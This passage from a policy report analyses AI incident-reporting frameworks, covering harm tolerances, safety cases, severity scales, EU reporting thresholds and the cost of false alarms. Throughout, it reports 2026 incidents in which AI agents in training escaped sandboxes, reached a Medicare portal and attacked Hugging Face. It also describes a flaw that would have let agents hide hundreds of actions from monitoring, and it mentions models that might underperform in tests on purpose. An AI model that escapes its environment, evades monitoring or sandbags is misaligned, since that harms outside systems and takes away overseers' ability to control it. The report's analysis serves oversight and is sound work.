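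A larger sample would make the limit more sensitive, but sampling is probably not the largest source of error. Companies find these conversations with a *classifier*, a program that sorts them automatically. Suppose 0.07% of users show the signs, and the classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.07% + 0.01%, or 0.073%. If an update doubles the false flags to two in 10,000, the measured rate rises to 0.083%, which is above the limit even though no user's condition has changed.

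Errors can also hide a real increase. If the updated classifier detects only 70% of cases and the true rate climbs to 0.09%, the measured rate is 0.7 × 0.09% + 0.01%, which is again 0.073%. The measured rate hasn't changed, even though the number of people in difficulty has risen by 29%. OpenAI has acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures for rare events.

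A new definition can cause a larger jump than either error. If OpenAI merged its category for psychosis and mania with suicidal planning, the rate would rise from 0.07% to between 0.15% and 0.22%, depending on how many users fell into both groups. Whenever a company changes a classifier or definition, it should run the old and new methods on the same sample and report both results, so that the series stays comparable. Clinicians could also review a random selection of conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag.

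An average can hide harm to a small group as well. Suppose 5% of users are minors and their rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, while everyone else's stays at 0.07%. The overall rate rises to only 0.0735%, below the limit of 0.078%. A regulator concerned about children would have to set a separate tolerance for them. OpenAI already estimates users' ages to apply different safeguards, so it could calculate the rate for minors. Errors in the age estimates would affect the result.

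### Does a tolerance normalise the harm?

A tolerance based on today's rate can look like permission to harm half a million people a week. The objection has force because nobody outside the companies has decided that 0.07% is acceptable. The figure is the rate OpenAI found, and if measured rates like this become official baselines, the company with the worst record gets the most generous limit. The comparison with fraud is also imperfect because suicide is irreversible, while a bank can refund a customer who was defrauded.

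Without a tolerance, however, companies still operate at some rate of harm and decide for themselves when a change is worth mentioning. Gomez and colleagues point out that each developer then sets its own baseline without outside examination. If a limit were published, critics could at least dispute it.

Keeping the alarm separate from the goal answers much of the objection. The alarm shows when something has changed. A target that falls over time can require the company to reduce the harm even when no alarm sounds. The authorities should also hear about a standing condition once, when somebody first discovers it, whatever its rate. For some harms, such as sexual images of children, no level of tolerance is defensible.

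The baseline should also stay fixed. If a company compares each month only with the one before, a rise of 3% a month never exceeds a limit set 11% above the baseline, as in the example. After a year the rate has grown by 43%, from 0.07% to 0.10%. The same rise would pass the limit in the fourth month if it were measured against the original baseline. Any change to the baseline should therefore require the regulator's approval, because a company whose figures are worsening has a reason to ask for a new one.

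## Safety cases as a check on a reporting framework

A tolerance works only if a company measures the harm, notices when it exceeds the limit and tells an authority that can act. Every other trigger depends on a similar chain. Engineers in dangerous industries can check such chains with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their models, and an analyst can use the same structure to find weak points in a reporting framework.

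### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "this plant is safe enough to operate". The author breaks it down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports each small claim and why the small claims together establish the large one.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the *scope*, the conditions under which the argument holds. In its sketch of a case for an AI model, the developer must show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The scope covers a year of expected improvements in prompts and in the software around the model, and a limited amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new case for anything beyond that.

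A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Suppose a developer claims that its sandbox keeps AI agents off the internet and cites 1,000 test runs without a recorded escape. A critic could attack the case in three ways:

- **Rebut the claim.** An agent reached the internet in run 1,001.
- **Undermine the evidence.** The logs covered only half of the runs.
- **Undercut the inference.** The logs are complete, but the runs used a weaker model than the one the developer now wants to test.

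The author has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a better sandbox or a narrower claim. If none of these works, the doubt stays on record for the decision-maker. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the author's argument convinces them otherwise.

### From industrial plants to AI training

Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies there used to show that they were safe by following design rules, but after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules did not encourage companies to assess their own systems thoroughly. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must now approve a safety case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

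The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since built templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases. Early examples were thought experiments. In one, Anthropic imagined a developer that could not rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately underperform in tests and undermine monitoring.

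Later work dealt with real models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a case that divided the risk into nine pathways. The team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three large ones, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how the evidence fitted together.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, company procedures and incident investigations.

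Several of the guidelines would produce records that a reporting framework needs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, along with live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover a model's use inside the company or its release to customers.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Buhl and colleagues describe review by an independent third party as typical, so OpenAI's procedure is weaker on this point unless it also uses outside reviewers.

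Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed shared industry standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.

### A reporting framework written as a safety case

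All these safety cases concern an AI model or its training. Nobody appears to have published one for an incident reporting framework, so the version here is this report's own construction. Its top claim has the form:

*A named authority learns of a given type of event in time to act.*

The claim needs to name both the authority and the event, because a framework may work well for stolen model weights and badly for escaped agents. For California, the claim might be that the Office of Emergency Services learns of an AI agent's escape from a developer's test environment in time to warn the organisations that the agent might attack. Five subclaims must be true for this claim to hold. The table lists each one with evidence that could support it and a defeater from the breaches of 2026. The defeaters for the last four subclaims assume that legislators have amended SB 53 to cover such escapes.

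| Subclaim | Evidence that could support it | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| *Defined:* the rule covers the event | Lawyers apply the wording to past and invented cases | The Office said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold |
| *Observed:* somebody with a duty to report has the facts | Monitoring detects test events that staff have planted | OpenAI took 44–74 days to learn of its agents' access to the Medicare portal |
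| *Recognised:* that person or company sees that the rule applies | Staff classify realistic cases correctly in an exercise | An alert on 27 June led OpenAI staff to the agents, and they let the test continue |
| *Reported on time:* the report arrives before the useful period ends | Records give the dates of the event, its discovery and the report | Fifteen days from OpenAI's finding of 5 July end on 20 July, after the attack |
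| *Received by someone able to act:* the Office can warn the right people | The Office reaches likely targets in a drill | No public data appear to show how quickly it could do so |

The fifth step of a walkthrough produces defeaters by identifying the words or missing facts that stopped a report. The analyst attaches each defeater to the subclaim it contradicts. In the sixth step, the analyst changes one fact and repeats the walkthrough to see whether a repair would be enough. In the Californian example, amending the definition would restore the first subclaim but leave the other four in doubt. A legislator who read only the Office's statement about the threshold could easily believe that a wider definition would solve the problem.

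A report can also meet the 15-day legal deadline and still come too late to be useful. If the 15 days had started on 26 May, when one team saw agents on the internet without permission, OpenAI's report would have been due on 10 June, 31 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Counted from 5 July, the deadline would have fallen nine days after the attack began. The subclaim therefore has to refer to the useful period, because a company could meet every legal deadline while the top claim was false.

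The defeater for the last subclaim is a lack of evidence. In a safety case, the subclaim fails until somebody tests it, whereas in an ordinary policy debate people might give the Office the benefit of the doubt.

Evidence in favour of a subclaim needs the same scrutiny. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face agents' recorded activity to test its claim that its new monitoring would have caught them. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This supports the claim that OpenAI would now observe such an escape, but the engineers knew about the attack when they built the system, and the next attack may look different.

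Outside reviewers have also found a reason to distrust a log that shows few or no incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the repairs, so this defeater is only partly answered.

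A safety case sometimes needs a narrower claim. Gomez and colleagues concluded that their framework performed reliably for incidents that start at a distinct moment, are individually severe and have an identifiable AI cause. Those three conditions would define the scope of the claim. A government that adopted the framework could then claim that the framework catches major cyberattacks, but would need separate evidence to claim the same for psychological harm from chatbots.

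### Putting numbers on the chain

The five subclaims form a chain, and an analyst can multiply their success rates as along a branch of an event tree. Suppose that, for one type of event:

- the rule covers 95% of the events that the authority needs to hear about;
- somebody with a duty to report observes 70% of those;
- that actor recognises 80% of the observed events as reportable;
- 90% of the recognised events lead to a report on time;
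- the authority is able to act on 90% of those reports.

The probability that the whole chain works is:

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

The authority would learn in time of fewer than half the events. Extending the definition to cover every event would raise that share only to 45%, while raising the observation rate from 70% to 90% would raise it to 55%. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each of the five steps would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

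These rates are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps. The 80% must therefore be the recognition rate among events that somebody has observed. Suppose half the developers are careful, observing 95% of events and able to recognise 95% of those they see, while the other half observe 45% and can recognise 65% of those. The simple averages are still 70% and 80%. But most observed events now come from careful developers, who also recognise more of them, so the recognition rate among observed events is about 85% and the overall result rises to 0.46. An analyst who tested recognition in an exercise with all developers, then multiplied the average by the other rates, would underestimate the framework's overall result.

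The real values are seldom known, especially for observation. Events that nobody noticed appear in no record, so an authority cannot use the reports it received to calculate the share of events it missed. California's annual totals will have this limitation. Serious events are also rare, so estimates based on them are imprecise. If companies recognised ten incidents and reported all ten on time, that record would still be consistent with a true on-time reporting rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

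Companies could estimate some rates without waiting for disasters. They could plant simulated escapes in their logs and count how many the monitors detect. They could also search the same records twice by different methods. For example, live monitoring might find 40 events, and a later search of the transcripts might find 30, including 21 that monitoring had already caught. The estimated detection rate for monitoring would then be 21 ÷ 30, or 70%, and the estimated total would be 40 ÷ 0.7, or about 57 events. This assumes that the two searches miss events independently. If both overlook the same subtle behaviour, the true total is higher and the detection rate lower than estimated.

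Where such estimates are unavailable, a range is more honest than a single figure. If the observation rate were between 30% and 90% and the other rates were unchanged, the chain would work between 18% and 55% of the time. Even at the top of that range, the framework would miss nearly half the events.

### Incidents as evidence against a developer's own case

Incident reports can also help check safety cases. An incident may contradict a particular claim in a developer's argument that its model or its tests are safe. A regulator with both documents can ask which claim failed and what else depended on it. Buhl and colleagues list this as a benefit of writing the argument down, because readers can see how a change in the evidence affects the whole argument.

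The breaches of 2026 had this effect at OpenAI, even though it had not yet adopted safety cases. The agents' escape disproved the assumption that sandboxes would contain them. OpenAI now accepts that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it also monitors its models in most internal and external uses.

Some incidents weaken the evidence for many claims at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. Every earlier claim about a similar model that relied on the old evaluations deserved to be rechecked, even if that model had not misbehaved.

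A near miss can support one claim in a safety case and weaken another. In September, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The event is evidence against the claim that agents in training cannot reach the internet, and for the claim that staff will notice quickly if they do.

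In 2015 the safety researchers Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which a company keeps revising as data arrive from the system in use. Engineers of self-driving vehicles do something similar with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer has adequate support. If a carmaker claims that its vehicles detect pedestrians reliably, the indicator might be the number of late detections per million miles. The carmaker can then learn that the claim is failing before a vehicle hits anyone.

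OpenAI's target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes could serve as an indicator for the claim that staff can intervene before an agent does damage. However, the 30 minutes start when a concern has surfaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Behaviour that no monitor flags would therefore never count as late. Legal deadlines that run from awareness have the same weakness. A second indicator, such as the share of planted events that monitoring detects, would help to address it.

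A reporting framework needs indicators too. One for the "observed" subclaim might be the share of known incidents that the developer detects within 15 days. Of the four cases in the earlier table of 2026 breaches, only the attack on Hugging Face would meet that limit, at nine days. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a regulator could reasonably ask the developers for an explanation.

A legislator could also connect the two systems by requiring a report whenever an incident contradicts a claim in a developer's safety case. This rule would apply even if no one was injured, and the company would know in advance which claims it had made. But companies might write claims too vague for any event to contradict. The regulator would have to reject claims without a measurable indicator and set some compulsory claims, for instance that agents in training cannot reach outside systems.

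The scope of the safety case also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. A company could argue that a failure in testing lies outside the safety case for its commercial product. That argument would be weak if testing and the product both relied on the same evidence that the model stays within its limits.

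### Objections to safety cases

Safety cases can suffer from confirmation bias, because the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead and may look for evidence in its favour. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, argue that safety cases can create false assurance.

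Defeaters are a partial remedy because reviewers must look for reasons to reject the case. OpenAI's guidelines include recorded dissents, in which staff explain before a training run how it might go wrong. But employees may hesitate to block their own company's work, and the flaws that METR and Redwood found suggest that outside review helps. The same bias can affect a reporting framework, since the officials who wrote a rule would probably also write its safety case. Developers, victims and independent researchers should therefore be able to submit defeaters, and the officials should have to answer them in public where security allows.

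A tidy diagram can make a safety case look more thorough than it is. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but worried that they relied on listing risks, and doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Counting such attempts would make the evidence against a safety case more complete, although a developer may struggle to tell whether a model gave up strategically or just failed or abandoned its task.

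Good documents can also coexist with poor practice. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that specific rules or laws will not fix this without a change in the companies' culture. A written argument cannot answer that objection, but indicators based on what staff do, such as how often they stop a run after an alert, would at least test whether the culture matches the documents.

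The five subclaims for a reporting framework are open to the same criticism. They do not cover whether a report is accurate, whether a false report diverts the authority from a real emergency, or whether an attacker could learn from a leaked one. An author could add these to the list but cannot prove that the list is complete. The author should therefore state what the case leaves out, so that readers don't conclude that the industry is safe just because all five subclaims are satisfied.

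A safety case can examine only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured the failures of its long-running model, and a walkthrough based on past incidents would not have predicted them either. One response is to rely on safeguards that do not depend on the route. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet blocks many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has imagined. A rule that requires a report when an agent leaves its permitted environment applies whatever the agent was trying to do.

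Incident records can also give a rough idea of how much remains unforeseen. A statistical method from the 1950s, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

probability that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total incidents

If a regulator has 30 incident reports and six kinds of failure appear only once among them, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/30, or 20%. This estimate assumes that future incidents will have the same mix of failures as past ones. A more capable model may fail in ways that earlier models could not, so the chance is probably higher after a major release. A developer should therefore review its safety case then, even if no incident has contradicted it.

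## How to set an escalation threshold

A rule that requires a report whenever an AI agent leaves its permitted environment can cover failures that nobody foresaw. To be a usable threshold, it must also specify how far the agent must get, how sure the developer must be, how soon the report is due and who receives it. Drafters can keep these choices consistent by first identifying the decision that the report should make possible.

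### Working backwards from a decision

The procedure has six steps, shown here with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

1. **Choose the decision the report should enable.** "Keeping the authorities informed" is too vague to set a deadline by. A usable choice would be whether to warn organisations that escaped agents might attack.
2. **Find the latest useful moment.** This is the last point at which a warning could change the outcome, less the time the recipient needs to act. The attack began on 11 July. If an office needed two days to reach likely targets, the report had to arrive by 9 July.
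3. **Find the earliest actor able to see a relevant sign.** An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission around 26 May. Hugging Face had nothing to see before 11 July.
4. **Write the trigger in terms that this actor can test.** OpenAI could learn from its own records that an agent had reached a system outside the test. It could not learn from them whether anybody would be hurt.
5. **Set the value, the deadline and the recipient.** The value might be a single confirmed escape or a number of affected accounts.
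6. **Run the walkthrough again.** The analyst applies the draft to the original case, to variants with one fact changed, and to harmless events that should not lead to a report.

Sometimes the first warning sign appears too late for the planned response to help. The legislator then has to require better monitoring or have the threshold trigger a different decision, such as protecting later victims, because rewording the threshold cannot make the sign appear sooner.

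Gomez and colleagues would put more work before the fourth step. They describe triggers as the top of three layers. Triggers depend on agreed definitions of harm, and those definitions are useful only if somebody has the data to apply them. A legislator who writes triggers first may produce a framework that is "formally complete but operationally unimplementable". That is a real danger for psychological harm, which nobody has defined in measurable terms. It is a weaker reason to delay triggers for escaped agents, because the developer can recognise an escape without grading any harm. Gomez and colleagues themselves recommend using interim triggers, based on what developers can observe, until the definitions are finished.

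### How three laws set the bar

Many triggers depend on how bad the harm is, and lawmakers define severity in very different ways. The EU AI Act mostly uses the word "serious" without giving a number. That word can cover harms nobody anticipated, but two honest companies may interpret it differently, and neither can be sure it was right until a regulator or court decides.

California's SB 53 is known for two figures, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in property damage. Both appear in its definition of catastrophic risk (section 22757.11(c)(1), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), so they affect only two of the four kinds of critical safety incident: catastrophic risks that have materialised (clause (d)(2)) and deception of the developer (clause (d)(4)). The clauses on model weights (d)(1) and loss of control (d)(3) contain neither figure, and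 the bodily injury they require need not be serious.

Gomez and colleagues give an example of harm that would fall below the figures, a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. This holds under clause (d)(2) if the harm itself must reach catastrophic scale, which the statute leaves unclear. The figures may also stay unchanged for a long time. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but the statute does not require it to review the figures for harm.

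DORA, the EU regulation for financial firms, takes a middle approach. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets six criteria, each with its own threshold.

| Criterion | What exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart that is especially important to the firm or the market |
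| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data | A loss of data, or of its accuracy or secrecy, that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with rules; or a malicious intrusion that may cause data losses |
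| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

An incident is "major", and so reportable, if it affects a critical service and exceeds at least two of these thresholds. Suppose a bank's payment app fails for three hours and locks out 120,000 of its three million clients. The bank must report the failure because it affects more than 100,000 clients, even though that is only 4% of them, and lasts more than two hours. If engineers had restored the app in 90 minutes, the failure would have met only the client threshold, but a single newspaper article about it would have met a second and made it major.

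Under DORA, a successful, malicious and unauthorised intrusion that may cause data losses is also major by itself, since it always counts as affecting a critical service. The European Commission explains that such intrusions can have serious consequences even when nobody yet knows their effects. Gomez and colleagues leave this rule out of their summary of DORA, although it is the part most useful for AI. If Hugging Face had been a bank, it would have had to report the break-in without first counting its losses. The rule would fit OpenAI's finding of 5 July less well, because OpenAI's own agents had taken control of its server, and a lawyer could dispute whether software with no criminal behind it acts maliciously.

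Legislators can copy DORA's structure more safely than its numbers. DORA's figure of 100,000 people is 0.0125% of users for a service with 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is more than five times that, so such a service would exceed a limit set at DORA's figure every week.

### A five-level scale of harm

Gomez and colleagues wanted a threshold between "serious" and a billion dollars. They used a scale from the AI harm framework of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Repository later added measurable criteria to that scale.

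| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Little or no discernible impact |
| 2. Minor | Limited impact that is easy to remedy |
| 3. Substantial | Significant impact that requires intervention |
| 4. Severe | Serious and possibly lasting impact |
| 5. Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible harm, including deaths or major infrastructure failure |

An assessor grades an incident separately in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. Level 4 or 5 in any one category leads to escalation.

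The ten categories don't include psychological harm, so the assessor has to divide a user's delusion or dependence among categories meant for other things. The measurable criteria for level 4 also describe tangible losses. In the ten-incident test, neither the Grok images nor the harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, though both scored level 3 in several. In its longer paper, the team calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm.

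A new category would help only if clinicians could define its levels. Gomez and colleagues propose that clinicians, safeguarding experts, developers and policymakers define them together. For example, level 3 might mean distress that needs treatment, and level 4 a hospital admission. A developer would rarely see either outcome, so it would also need signs it can measure in conversations. Somebody would then have to check how well those signs predict what happens to users.

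The scale also has no way to combine several categories at level 3, since ranks cannot be added. Gomez and colleagues mention a formula for overall impairment, which multiplies the cost per affected person or organisation by the number affected and by the irreversible share of the damage, then adds the cost of reaching a new working state. The formula works for lost money but not for humiliation, and they include it only as background, without using it to decide on escalation.

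A simpler approach, suggested by DORA, is to count the thresholds an incident meets instead of adding its severity levels. An AI framework could escalate any incident that reaches level 4 in one category or level 3 in three. But this could count the same harm more than once. One fake nude image can violate privacy, infringe civil rights and qualify as malicious content, all through the same injury to the same person. So the rule should count a category only if it describes a separate consequence, such as losing a job after the image spreads.

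### Adjusting for vulnerable people

The same content can do more damage to one person than to another. Gomez and colleagues cite a sexualised image of a child and a chatbot that reinforces the delusions of someone with psychosis. They propose that harm to vulnerable people count as more severe, and that developers identify these people using flags they already generate, such as estimated age and signs of mental illness.

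An increase of one level would have changed the Grok result, because level 3 would have become level 4. But if every bad conversation with a ChatGPT user who shows signs of psychosis or mania also moved up a level, the authorities would receive a constant stream of escalations. The increase should therefore apply only to distinct incidents, with tolerances for continuing harm.

Account flags also describe the wrong person in some cases. The user who asked Grok for an image was usually not the person in it, so the developer has to examine the image to determine whether the victim was a child. A company that never estimates its users' ages would have no flags and would therefore report lower severity, which gives companies a reason not to estimate ages. A rule could remove that incentive by treating users of unknown age as minors on any service open to minors.

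For sexual images of children, a trigger based on the type of harm is better than any adjustment to the threshold. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity cited by Gomez and colleagues, reported more than 8,000 cases of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025. Child-protection hotlines can handle individual images, but an AI regulator needs to know when a particular model or feature is producing them. One confirmed case should be enough to require a report to the regulator.

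### Measurable signs and legal standards

A company's engineers can apply a numerical threshold at any hour, but they need a lawyer to judge whether an incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues point out that the company would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of those infringements in its own data. They recommend that lawyers and engineers agree on measurable proxies before an incident happens.

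For a hiring tool, a proxy could be a gap between men's and women's selection rates that exceeds a set size for four weeks. Such a gap can be a good reason to report even though it does not prove discrimination, since the two groups of applicants may differ. It would trigger a report to the authority, but whether the company broke the law would still depend on the legal standard. Companies might report more readily if the rule made clear that a report is not an admission of breaking the law.

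EU cybersecurity law already contains a proxy of this kind. Under NIS2, companies must report "significant" incidents. For certain digital infrastructure companies, a later regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, counts an incident as significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies must therefore report some incidents before any loss occurs. The fixed sum means that a very large company must report a large loss even if it is a small percentage of its turnover.

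The proxy measures the reporting company's own loss. This flaw would matter more in AI, because a developer whose agent breaks into other people's systems may lose very little. DORA's €100,000 threshold has the same limitation. An AI rule should count outsiders' losses too, but the developer can rarely see those, which is another reason to prefer triggers based on what the agent did.

Any published number also invites companies to stay just below it. There are several ways to do so:

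- **Splitting.** A company records one long event as several short ones. DORA counters this by combining repeated incidents with the same apparent cause and by making firms check for them every month.
- **Favourable estimates.** A company that has not counted the victims assumes that there were few. DORA requires an estimate based on comparable periods.
- **Adjusting the system to the rule.** If the trigger were an hour outside the sandbox, a developer could restart its agents every 55 minutes without making anyone safer.
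- **Moving the boundary.** A developer could declare the whole internet a "permitted environment". To prevent this, it should have to record the limits of each test before the test begins.

These predictions are based on incentives, not on documented behaviour by AI companies. But the American data-breach laws that exempt encrypted records show that companies do use such gaps. A legal standard is harder to game in this way, but it leaves more room for dispute. The most robust design uses both, requiring a company to report whenever it exceeds the numerical threshold or has good reason to think an event below it is serious.

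### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A trigger also needs a standard of certainty. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected incident is real. Escalating a real case brings a net benefit *B*, after the costs of the response, and escalating a false one costs *C*. Both are measured against doing nothing. The expected gain from escalating is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so the authority should hear of the case if:

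p > C / (C + B)

If a false alarm does as much harm as escalating a real case does good, the threshold is a 50% chance that the case is real. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%. Requiring proof before escalation therefore makes sense only when false alarms are much more harmful than missed incidents.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer carries out a million agent runs a month, and an agent escapes in 10 of them. The developer's detector catches 9 of the 10 escapes and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other runs, or about 1,000 runs. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts are real, so p, the probability that an alert is real, is about 0.9%, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of ordinary runs. If a false report costs €20,000 in staff time at the company and the authority, and a true one brings a net benefit of €1 million, the threshold is 20,000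 / 1,020,000, or about 2%. Because p is below this threshold, the developer should not forward every alert.

Now suppose its staff check each alert first, at €200 per alert. They keep 8 of the 9 real cases and dismiss 95% of the false alerts, leaving 50 false ones. The probability that a remaining alert is real is 8/58, or 14%, well above the threshold.

| Policy | Real cases reported | False reports | Net value per month |
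|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Report every alert | 9 | 1,000 | −€11 million |
| Check first, then report | 8 | 50 | +€6.8 million |

The check misses one real escape but makes reporting worthwhile when there are ten escapes a month. If there were one a month, only about 1.6% of the checked cases would be real, and the developer should not report them without a better test.

For a possible catastrophe, nobody can estimate B with confidence. An official can instead rearrange the formula to B > C × (1 − p) / p, which shows how large the benefit must be to justify a response. If there is a 2% chance that a stolen model will lead to an attack that a €1 million response would prevent, the response is justified when preventing the attack is worth more than €49 million. Few people would dispute that preventing a mass-casualty attack is worth more than this.

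The threshold also rises as the useful period runs out, because a report can achieve less and B falls. If B falls from €1 million to €100,000 in the example, the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. While a company waits for better evidence, the threshold may rise faster than the evidence improves. In this calculation, the irreversibility of a harm increases B, not p.

The formula also explains why companies set high thresholds for themselves. If the developer pays the whole €20,000 for a false alarm but receives only €20,000 of the €1 million benefit, because the likely victims are outsiders, its own threshold is 50%, compared with 2% for the public. A regulator can narrow the difference by protecting honest reports from penalties, which lowers the company's C, or by fining concealment, which raises its B. When a report names a person, C must also include the harm to anyone wrongly suspected,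 so the threshold is higher.

### An early warning, then the details

A short first notice takes less work than a full report, so it can have a lower threshold. NIS2 and DORA both divide reporting into stages. The NIS2 periods below follow the text at Springlex (2022), and the DORA periods come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

| Stage | NIS2 | DORA |
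|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of awareness; any suspicion of a malicious act or a cross-border impact | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; what happened, which thresholds it exceeded, how the firm found it |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of awareness; a first assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the attacker if available | Within 72 hours of the first notice; when the incident occurred, its type, the systems affected, technical traces |
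| Final report | One month after the second report | One month after the latest version of the second report; causes and costs |

The first notice is deliberately brief. A recital in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits it to what the authority needs to become aware of the incident. DORA's first notice is also brief, which the European Commission explains by saying that firms should not have to write long reports while they are still handling the emergency. DORA also lets a firm tell the authority later that an incident was not major, so a mistaken first notice does little lasting damage.

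In the example with a million runs, an automatic notice costing €2,000 would lower the threshold to 0.2%, and even the unchecked alerts would pass it. But this calculation holds only if somebody reads the notices. If the authority could examine only 100 notices a month, chosen at random from 1,009, it would on average find fewer than one of the nine real escapes. If it received only the 58 checked cases, it could read them all and find eight. A low threshold for early warnings must therefore match the recipient's capacity, and developers should still remove obvious errors.

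DORA has a weakness that AI legislators should not copy. A firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major must report it within four hours of classifying it, but the article on time limits sets no deadline for the classification itself. A reluctant firm could keep deliberating, although its first notice would show the delay because it must give the times of both detection and classification. An AI rule could require the same times and add a limit, such as 48 hours, after which the company must report any case it has not ruled out.

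According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, NIS2 also requires the receiving authority or response team to reply without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, with initial feedback, and guidance if the company asks for it. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but sets no deadline. A quick reply gives companies a reason to report early, since they may get help while they still need it.

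### Who should receive the report

The recipient should be the body that can make the decision chosen in the first step. This is the police for an imminent attack on a person, and it may be a national regulator for a flaw in one company's product. Neither can do much with a report that can only be understood by comparing it with other companies' reports.

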